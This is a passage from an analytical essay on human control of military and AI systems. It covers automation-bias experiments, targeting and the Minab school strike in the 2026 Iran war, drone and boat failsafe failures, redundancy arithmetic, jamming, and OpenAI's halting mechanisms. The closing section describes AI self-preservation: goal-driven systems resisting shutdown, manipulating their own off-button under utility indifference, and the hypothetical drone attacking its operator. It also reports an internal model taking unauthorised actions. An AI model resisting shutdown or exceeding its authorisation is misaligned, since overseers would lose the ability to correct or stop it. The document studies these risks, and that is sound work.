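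Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A humanoid robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

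They did this with no deadline, since the final image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted. The extra time helped little because the evidence was gone and they had to rely on memory. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real targeting, and it is reasonable to defer to a partner you believe is competent when you are unsure. Still, an analyst who receives a target without the footage behind it is in a similar position.

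It isn't clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author from Britain's defence research laboratory, describes an experiment in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, which was wrong for 40 of the 80 faces. On average, participants' answers matched the wrong guidance for 17.9 of those 40 faces when it came from AI and 16.7 when it came from humans, a difference small enough to be chance.

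People would have made many of those errors without the AI's advice. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right about 67% of the time, which means about 13 wrong answers for every 40 faces. Wrong AI advice therefore added roughly five errors per 40 faces.

Advice can also influence moral choices. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US cadets who worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 48% changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human assistants. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers did so again. The study had no group that answered twice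 without advice, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to persuasion.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, even though they could see the whole image.

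Haste matters most for a time budget, but there is less evidence on it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did appear to make the bias more severe, since people gave more weight to the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. Tiredness is another risk. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve detection when people were alert. When people were tired, their detection with the cues held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

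The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a set of face-matching experiments from 2026, found that performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites early evidence that people resist bad advice better if they make up their own minds before seeing it. In all the aircraft and drone experiments, participants made their own judgment first. Maven draws its box around a possible target before the analyst has judged the image, so those experiments may understate the problem in a real headquarters.

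Better software does not remove automation bias, and it can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Better software can still reduce the total number of mistakes. If software is wrong about one target in ten and people catch 80% of its errors, mistakes about 2% of targets get through. If it is wrong about one in a hundred and complacent people catch only 20%, the figure is 0.8%. But a commander who still counts on people to catch 80% would expect it to be 0.2%.

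### How fast was targeting in the Iran campaign?

In the 2026 war, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, write that this used to take hours or days. The figure of minutes does not include the time a commander then spent on the information.

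US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, but the published totals don't show whether approval was hurried. Working around the clock, a single team would have had about four minutes per target, while 20 teams working in parallel would have had about 85. Many targets were probably also on lists that planners had drawn up before the war. To judge whether approval was hurried, we would need to know how many people approved targets, how long they spent on each, and how often they rejected one.

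Most of these decisions also had a different kind of deadline from those in the missile and munition cases. Staff may have to decide quickly about a mobile launcher because it could drive away. When they rush a decision about a building, the pressure usually comes from the pace commanders have set for the campaign.

### What is known about the Minab school strike

A strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. Iranian media reported 175 deaths. A UN mission later counted 157 and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

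By September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In June, President Trump said he had seen nothing to make him believe that the missile was American. An investigation began in March, but its findings were still unreleased in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cited CNN. The findings had still not been released in late October.

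What the public knows about the cause therefore comes mainly from leaks, many of them to Bloomberg. The best-supported explanation, proposed by Kevin Baker, is an out-of-date record of a former Revolutionary Guard site. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the intelligence record was not updated after the site changed.

Bloomberg's sources said in June that an American intelligence analyst had worked out in 2019 that the site was a school and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official database that the military uses to prepare strikes, so the correction never reached the commanders. This account comes from a summary by the Russian broadcaster RT, which E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted on a web forum in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*.

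If this is right, the military had more than six years to intervene. The analyst noticed the error and decided to correct it, but the correction failed at the sending step. There may also have been some time to intervene after the missiles were launched. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) identifies them as two Tomahawks, which fly at about the speed of an airliner and need nearly half an hour to cover 400 kilometres. But an abort command can only help if someone who can send it knows that something is wrong.

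AI's role is less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Erfan, who writes a partisan newsletter, summarises another Bloomberg report in which officials involved in the unreleased review listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, gave his opinion in October that a person had made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, since software could have recommended a target based on an outdated record and a person could then have approved it.

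There is little evidence for the stronger claim that Anthropic's Claude picked out the school. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for a European policy institute, called this "increasingly certain" in April. They cite a Substack post and a *Guardian* article, but according to the article's headline, AI "got the blame" and the truth is "far more worrying". Later reports name Maven, which contains several kinds of software, but do not establish what any language model did.

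Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This could help if the software checks fresh imagery or the analysts' tools that the official database missed. If it draws on the same database, it will repeat the error, and people may trust the target more because a second system has confirmed it.

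### Is approval at this speed still control?

Critics argue that human approval in these conditions is nominal. Küsters and Conradie accept that the United States and Israel both give people formal authority to veto each target, but argue that automation bias, opaque software and pressure for results make a veto unlikely. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a hypothetical commander who learns that Russian tanks are crossing into NATO territory and has minutes to choose among an AI's proposed responses. It warns that such deadlines could reduce human judgement to "a procedural step". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point.

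The critics' evidence from the battlefield is mixed. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generated suspected militants as targets in Gaza, suggested that officers had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early targeting AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the US military tried it out. He reports that harm rose when the AI was introduced, but the timing alone can't show that AI caused the increase.

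Others reply that people can exercise control before the moment of use. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that someone who sets an office thermostat controls the temperature, even if the device makes every later adjustment and nobody can touch it until morning. If a visitor then falls ill from the cold, the fault lies with the person who forgot about the visitor. Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons that nobody can recall. If commanders choose the targets, area and conditions of use with care, the weapon extends their will, and they remain responsible for what it does. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, control starts even earlier, with the people who fund, design and test a weapon, because they have more influence over an autonomous system than the soldier who launches it.

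An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a safeguard for whole conflicts, modelled on one used by stock markets. In May 2010 automated trading helped push an American share index down by more than 9% in minutes, and human traders made the fall worse by selling. Stock markets responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. Armed forces would build in a similar mechanism to pause AI-driven attacks when fighting escalated past a set threshold, while keeping surveillance running. The essay notes one weakness, which is that an aggressor might stay just below the threshold. The larger difficulty is that no one can halt both sides in a war the way a stock exchange can halt every trader.

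In the Minab case, defenders of limits set in advance have a strong reply to their critics. Another hour of review would probably have achieved nothing, because everyone approving the strike would have been reading the same outdated record. A rule set in advance, such as a ban on striking any building that nobody has checked against recent imagery, might have saved the school. In fast engagements, requiring a person to approve each shot could leave a ship defenceless.

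The critics' best answer is that Minab was a failure of control set in advance. Planners had recorded the site as military, and the record stayed the same after the facts changed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado likewise relied on preset classification criteria that were too broad. Wood explicitly assumes that those who set the limits act in good faith, but officers under pressure for results can set loose limits as easily as they can approve targets without proper scrutiny. Someone still has to be able to notice when a limit no longer fits and stop the attack.

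Each side seems to be right in different cases, depending on the time budget. When the time needed exceeds the time available, as it does for the ship's crew in the table, control has to come from limits set beforehand, and the operator's approval is not a safeguard. When the target is a building, there is usually time for a real check, and the armed force can choose to take it. That check needs a person who can see evidence from outside the system that proposed the target and can refuse without being penalized. Adding such people to one office may only move the queue to the next, but a four-minute average doesn't justify leaving them out.

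## How do failsafes work, and how do they fail?

When nobody can intervene in time, the outcome depends on what the machine does by itself. A failsafe is a mechanism that puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. Each one has a trigger, an action, and an intended safe state, and any of these can fail. The trigger may not fire, or may fire when nothing is wrong. The action may not work as intended. The system may also reach the planned state when that state is no longer safe.

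The main general standard for failsafe design is IEEE 7009-2024, which the engineering association IEEE (2024) published for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems of every kind. StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an entry in a European guide to standards, describes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, explains that the work drew partly on published literature. The graded scale suits military systems well, although the standard wasn't written specifically for them. Most of the aircraft in the accidents below had a failsafe on board, so having one is weak evidence that a system is safe.

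### Calling off an attack

In a mid-flight abort, an operator watching a munition's video sees that something is wrong and sends a command. The munition checks that the command is genuine, abandons the target and turns away. It then circles, flies to an empty area or crashes where it will do the least harm. The abort fails if the command does not arrive, or if it arrives too late for the munition to avoid the target.

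A weapons hold is an order to a whole unit, which a commander might give when friendly aircraft enter the area. In American air-defence doctrine, crews under this order may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. In this safe state, the battery's radars keep tracking but it does not fire. The self-defence exception is a weakness, because a crew that wrongly believes it is under attack, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, may still fire.

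Time and area limits work without a person or a radio link after launch. Planners load a boundary and a deadline, the weapon compares them with its own position and clock, and it breaks off the engagement when it reaches either. The Department's directive also lets the weapon request further input from its operator at that point, but it can't do so if its radio link is jammed. Area limits also depend on navigation, so if an enemy transmits false satellite signals, a weapon can leave its permitted area while its computer still places it inside. Neither limit protects a bus that drives into the area before the deadline.

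Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless when one of its parts, usually a battery, runs out for good. It deals with weapons that remain dangerous after an attack is over. A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days, once the battery has had time to die. If self-destruction and self-deactivation fail independently, the battery mechanism can fail in 1% of the mines that didn't destroy themselves, since 1% of 10% is one in a thousand. A dying battery is a very dependable trigger because it needs no sensor, link or software, but nobody can make it happen sooner.

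### When the radio link fails

Lost-link behaviour is the most important failsafe for uncrewed aircraft, since they cannot simply stop. The crew loads an emergency route before or during the flight, and the aircraft follows it if it stops receiving commands. The route typically leads towards the aircraft's base, where it can land or circle until the crew regains control. The aircraft is in a safe state when it is in a predictable place with enough fuel left for the crew to recover it.

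The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into the loss of an MQ-9A Reaper in May 2017 explains that the aircraft uses an uplink to receive commands and a downlink to show the crew what it is doing. Only the loss of the uplink triggers the emergency route. If the downlink alone fails, the crew can still command the aircraft but cannot see what it is doing. The procedure is therefore to switch off the uplink so that the failsafe takes over.

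The Reaper's crew had taken over from a distant crew who had been flying it by satellite, and they were about to land. Shortly after the handover, the pilot took the correct steps to send a new emergency route. His display briefly showed that the route was transmitting, but the aircraft never received it. About 20 minutes later, another Reaper, powered up on the ground at the same airfield, drowned out the downlink. The crew cut the uplink within a minute, and the aircraft turned away from the airfield.

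The Reaper was following the previous crew's emergency route, which still included points the aircraft had passed hours earlier and so led back into the mission area. The route's early stages also switched off the transmitters that the landing crew needed to see the aircraft again. The Reaper ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed. It cost $10.3 million, and nobody was hurt.

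The manufacturer found no fault in the aircraft, which had carried out its last valid instructions exactly. The investigator named the interference and the failure to get the new route to the aircraft as the two causes. Crews had also normally left old points in the route because doing so rarely mattered. Checking whether the aircraft had enough fuel for its stored route would have revealed the problem before the link failed.

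Cutting a drone's control link can be safer than keeping it, because a frozen workstation that still holds the link can prevent anyone else from taking over. In August 2021, an RQ-4, a large surveillance drone, crashed into a field after a workstation locked up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone* reports that a pilot's failure to cut a control link promptly was among the causes.

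### The Fire Scout and the Shadow

Unlike the Reaper's failsafe, which followed the wrong plan, the failsafe on a Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, did not follow its plan in August 2010. The helicopter lost contact about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), it should have returned to base but flew about 20 nautical miles in the wrong direction, into restricted airspace near Washington. The operators regained control after switching to another ground station.

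The Navy found a "software anomaly", restricted the fleet's flights and developed a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action also contributed. Reports differ on what the failsafe should have done. A Navy officer quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* expected the helicopter to return and land immediately, whereas Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) describes a program that would make it circle. People on the ground need to know which to expect so they can keep other aircraft out of the way.

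The Navy said the helicopter was still about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The second ground station may have prevented a much worse incident.

In January 2017, soldiers in southern Arizona launched a Shadow, a 450-pound Army surveillance drone, and lost contact almost at once. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, reported that the drone then flew about 630 miles without anyone in control. The Army searched nearby and concluded that it had probably broken up. A hiker found it in a tree near Denver nine days after launch.

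The RQ-7 Shadow's software could send it back to the launch point after a lost link, but published accounts do not explain why it failed to return. Scharre thought it plausible that the drone "just kept flying on the heading" it last had. The radar track only partly fits this explanation, since it shows the aircraft flying east and then turning sharply north. The Army was still investigating in April, according to DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL* (2017).

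The Shadow's ground station had a range of about 77 miles, so after roughly the first hour no command from Arizona could have reached the drone. Any failsafe after that had to be on board. A limit on distance from the launch point could have ended the flight over empty country, if the fault had not also affected the drone's navigation.

### Ending a flight on purpose

Flight termination deliberately crashes or destroys an aircraft to protect people elsewhere. The operator or an onboard timer cuts the engine, steers the aircraft into the ground or sea, or sets off an explosive charge. This is safe only if the wreckage lands in an empty place, so the steps for choosing that place matter as much as the command to crash.

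The Navy did this with another Fire Scout, which was returning to the frigate *Simpson* from a surveillance mission. NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps* reports that the aircraft could not lock on to the automatic landing system it needed to come aboard. After several approaches, the operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and ended the flight. The crew recovered it from the water at night. The operators had time, a working link and open sea, and the failsafe worked as intended.

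A termination command is dangerous if someone can give it by accident. On the frigate *Halyburton*, an operator's headset cord touched the space bar on a Fire Scout control station and started the self-destruct countdown. The Pentagon tester's June 2011 report, quoted by UAS Vision, traced this to a software fault that made the space bar act like the enter key. Fox News explained that the aircraft survived because self-destruction required several steps. Those steps would also slow down an operator who needed to destroy the aircraft.

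### Boats that stop in the wrong place

A stopped drone boat can still be hit by another, even though boats seem easier to make safe than aircraft because they can stop where they are. In July 2025, one drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported the accident that August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the struck vessel as immobile and adrift.

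When the boat stopped, it became an obstacle. A group of vessels is in a safe state only if the others detect the stopped boat or receive a warning from it, and then slow down or steer clear.

A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another autonomous vessel when that vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical care. A vessel under tow should not be able to start its engine, and this is easier to guarantee with a physical disconnect than with a software setting.

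*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story carried in full by Dawn, attributes both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That account comes from one anonymous person with direct knowledge, and the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, but did not publicly blame the company. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

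If the anonymous account is right, the accidents show a problem with buying a boat from one company and its autonomy software from another. A stop command has to pass through both companies' software and mean the same thing in each.

### Handing control to something simpler

Run-time assurance keeps a system working when its main software is too complex to check in advance. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) sets out in four parts:

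- a high-performance primary controller, which engineers may not have fully verified
- a monitor that checks for approaching violations of a safety limit
- a backup controller that continuously computes a safe response
- a switch that gives control to the backup when the monitor detects danger

A predicted violation triggers the backup, so it can act before an accident. The primary controller can be a neural network that no one fully understands, because safety depends on the other three parts, which engineers can usually keep simple enough to verify.

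The best-known military example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, supervises a human pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command that provides combat aircraft, lists as a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

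A simplified calculation shows why the timing is hard. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, losing 125 metres of height each second. If the system needs one second to level the wings, and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, the aircraft loses 125 metres in the first step and about 215 in the second. The system has to act at least 340 metres above the ground. A trigger at 400 metres leaves a margin of 60 metres, or about half a second, for errors in the map and sensors. A trigger at 1,000 metres would be safer in this dive, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

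The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) has a good record. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The maker has an interest in that count, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports a similar one, with 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. In one case, a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness during a high-gravity manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning light, but the system flew the recovery (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

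*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory estimates that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of such crashes, which suggests that it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. However, a count of saves does not measure how often the system intervened needlessly.

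The same principle can be used to supervise software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on tests of a modified F-16, notes that run-time assurance works for complex flight controllers as well as for human pilots. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues remove the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Instead, the system checks plans during operation. An aircraft moves to a new plan only if the checks show it to be safe, and otherwise keeps to one that has already passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

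All of this works because "do not hit the ground" is easy to express in numbers. A monitor can enforce a boundary, a minimum height or a limit on ammunition in the same way, but it has no comparable measurement to distinguish a school from a barracks. Run-time assurance can therefore keep an autonomous aircraft within its permitted area, but it can't guarantee that the aircraft selects a lawful target there.

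### Stopping a model that runs as a service

The operators of a language model that many people use over a network can halt a job, withdraw access or return to an earlier version. The clearest public account of halting jobs comes from the AI company OpenAI, whose *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* covers that system in more detail.

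凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a job's access to a model. Monitoring software flags the job and sends its identity to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check whether it still has permission, and refuse. This can take up to 35 seconds because the computers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking at every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse requests by default.

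Some failsafes trigger without a human decision. An OpenAI training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. An on-the-loop weapon, by contrast, keeps operating unless a human intervenes.

The 35 seconds would be too long for the 20-second engagements in the time budget, but short enough for most planning work. The figure also covers only OpenAI's research jobs, not a model on a classified military network. Halting a model also doesn't reverse what it has already done. If the model has sent a list of targets to another program, somebody has to find the list and withdraw it.

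An AI system can be set to refuse every request when its control system fails. This is sensible in a laboratory, where a false stop wastes some computing time. With the same default, a military headquarters could lose its planning software in the middle of an operation because of a fault in the off switch. Armed forces could still choose this default, but they would need staff who can take over the software's work immediately.

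An administrator can withdraw a model's access from one person, unit or program while the model keeps running for everyone else. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI halted staff access to an internal model that had taken actions its users had not authorised. The company studied the failures, added tests, rebuilt part of its monitoring and then restored access with restrictions. A headquarters could use the same method to cut off one cell whose results looked wrong while the other cells kept their access.

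Operators can reverse a faulty update by keeping the last version that worked and sending requests back to it, which restores service faster than repairing the new version. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that disrupted one model for about 20 minutes and web search for about 35, until engineers reversed it. That fault was in the surrounding software, where faults are easy to recognise because requests fail. If a new model gives fluent but worse advice, operators may not notice that it needs reversing. Returning to the older version also restores its faults, including any that the update had fixed.

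Restarting a paused system can also cause harm. In another incident at OpenAI, a circuit breaker had paused part of the system that allocates computers to models, but other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released, all the changes took effect at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about half an hour. Similarly, the pause in the Patriot battery that fired when it came off standby had held back an action without cancelling it. A failsafe needs a safe way to resume, which should start with clearing whatever built up during the pause.

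### Failing to stop and stopping wrongly

Every failsafe can miss, by failing to stop a system that should stop, or trip falsely, by stopping one that should continue. Measures that reduce one kind of error usually increase the other. Suppose a switch misses on 1% of the occasions when the system should stop and trips falsely on 2% of the occasions when nothing is wrong, and the designer adds a second, identical switch that fails independently. If either switch can stop the system, the miss rate falls to 0.01%, but the false trip rate rises to about 4%. If the system stops only when both switches trip, the false trip rate falls to 0.04%, but the miss rate rises to about 2%.

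If either switch can stop the system, a miss requires both to fail, which happens in 1% of 1% of real demands, or 0.01%. But a false trip from either switch also stops the system. Both avoid false trips 98% × 98% = 96.04% of the time, so the false trip rate rises from 2% to 3.96%.

If both switches must agree, they respond to a real demand 99% × 99% = 98.01% of the time, so misses rise to 1.99%. False trips fall to 2% × 2% = 0.04%, because both switches must err at once. The table also includes a common compromise, in which three switches are fitted and any two can trigger a stop.

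| Arrangement | Misses | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two can stop | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Both of two must agree | 1.99% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.12% |

The right choice depends on how often a stop is needed and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a force flies 10,000 missions, 100 of which need to be stopped. If both switches must trip to stop the system, the force can expect about two misses and four needless stops. If either switch can stop it, the force can expect almost no misses but about 392 needless stops. The second arrangement prevents about two misses but adds 388 needless stops, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 196 times as bad as a needless stop.

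For an armed drone over a town, a missed stop may well be that much worse than a needless one. It could kill a family, whereas a needless stop wastes a sortie. But when a gun is defending a ship against an incoming missile, a needless stop could let the missile sink the ship. The arrangement is also harder to justify when stops are rarely needed. If only ten of the 10,000 missions need a stop, a missed stop has to be nearly 2,000 times as bad as a needless one.

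### Why the switches are rarely independent

These figures hold only if the switches fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose both switches receive their commands by radio, and half of each switch's misses are caused by jamming that blocks both. Then both fail together in at least 0.5% of real demands, so the arrangement in which either switch can stop the system misses at about 50 times the rate in the table. If jamming causes all the misses, the extra switch prevents none of them.

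Shared software also makes false trips more common when both switches must agree. If a shared bug causes half of each switch's false trips, both switches make the same mistake at once, and the pair trips falsely about 1% of the time instead of 0.04%.

Average failure rates also understate the problem in war, because an enemy chooses when to jam. Two radio shutdown switches that work almost perfectly in a year of tests could both fail nearly every time they are needed during an attack.

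The lost Reaper had two links that looked independent, one through a ground antenna and one by satellite. The landing crew had switched off the satellite modem after the handover, which was common practice. Only a command over the ground link could switch the modem back on, so when that link failed, the backup was unavailable too.

A control link and its failsafe can also depend on the same hardware. In August 2017, an MQ-1B Predator permanently lost its link and crashed. Air Combat Command reported that the most likely cause was a failure of the aircraft's primary control module. If such a component also handles the emergency route, the fault that breaks the link also prevents the aircraft from following that route.

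Switches are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. Jamming can block a radio command, but not an onboard timer or a physical limit on fuel. The separate ground station that recovered the Fire Scout helped for the same reason, though it still relied on radio.

### What jamming does to a stopping rule

In war, a rule that stops the system when its link is lost gives the enemy a way to stop it, though the same rule is usually cautious in a peacetime test. A jammer needs only a strong enough signal in the right place, not passwords or access to the software. The Reaper's downlink failed because of a friendly aircraft on the same airfield, even though the crews had separated their frequencies as the manual required. A deliberate attacker should find it easier to disrupt the link.

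The enemy's gain from triggering a failsafe depends on the programmed response. A ground robot that brakes becomes a stationary target. An aircraft that returns home abandons its mission and may lead a watching enemy to its base. If it lands where it is, the enemy may capture it, and if it destroys itself, the enemy doesn't have to shoot it down. If a whole fleet follows the same rule, one jammer can put every vehicle in range out of action at the same time.

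Repeated false trips also change how people behave. Interference was common at the Reaper's airfield, and crews who lose missions to interference every week will want to lengthen the delay before the failsafe acts, or to turn it off.

The alternative is to let the machine continue without its link, which is one of the main military arguments for autonomy. According to the Reuters report on the drone boats, the United States aims to build a fleet that can move in swarms "without human command", whereas Ukraine's boats are mostly remote-controlled. But nobody can abort a weapon that keeps going after jamming cuts its link, so the enemy's jamming removes human control when the weapon is closest to using force.

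A reasonable compromise is to base the response to a lost link on the stage of the mission. A vehicle that loses its link before a person has approved a target should not attack, and should circle or withdraw by a route the enemy can't easily predict. After approval, it might complete that one attack within strict limits on time and area. Surveillance could continue throughout, since an aircraft that only watches does less harm. An enemy could still prevent attacks by jamming the link before approval.

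## Would the system itself resist being switched off?

Jamming, faults and human error can all keep a stop command from working, but a properly working machine would still stop if it received the command. For more than a decade, AI researchers have studied a possible exception, in which a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal could work as designed and still select actions that keep it running. The argument is sound for some kinds of AI, but it doesn't apply to most weapons that armed forces use today.

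### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

Suppose a supply robot scores 10 points for a delivery and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 8. If it could remove that risk by giving up one point, its expected score would rise to 9, so a robot that simply maximises its score would do so. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot doesn't need to fear death to act this way, because staying on helps with the delivery, as it would with almost any other goal.

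Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave a name to the quality that such a robot lacks. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it, which they take to include at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
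- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

Soares and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, deducting points for interfering with the switch, leaves the system's original reason to interfere in place, so the system still gains from any interference the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

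Another remedy is to reward the system for shutting down, but the reward must exactly match what the system expects to earn by carrying on. If the supply robot is sure to deliver when left alone, a reward below 10 points still gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, while a reward above 10 gives it a reason to cause shutdown, perhaps by misbehaving until somebody presses the button. At exactly 10, it has no reason to do either. Because the value of carrying on changes during a mission, a technique called utility indifference keeps adjusting the reward to match.

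Even rewarding the system for being shut down has odd results. Suppose a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The reward for shutdown equals the score the system would expect if nobody pressed the button. If the system builds a device that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the shutdown reward becomes 10 and the system gets 10 however the coin lands. The system therefore gains by arranging its own shutdown whenever its luck is bad. It also has no reason to make other machines under its control obey the button, which would be a serious defect in software that directs a group of drones. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements.

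### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 a story spread that a military drone had already behaved like this. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) quotes his account of a simulated drone tasked with destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on whether to strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. When its trainers deducted points for that, it attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

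No such test took place. *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023), a PolitiFact fact-check, reports that the Society corrected its account on 2 June. Hamilton said that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in simulation or otherwise, but he still called the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run such simulations.

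The thought experiment illustrates the toaster problem well, since penalizing the drone for killing the operator does not remove its reason to silence the operator. It also depends on a badly designed score, which gives points for destroying a site even after the operator has said no. If only approved targets earned points, the drone would gain nothing by attacking the operator, but it would have a reason to obtain approvals it should not get.

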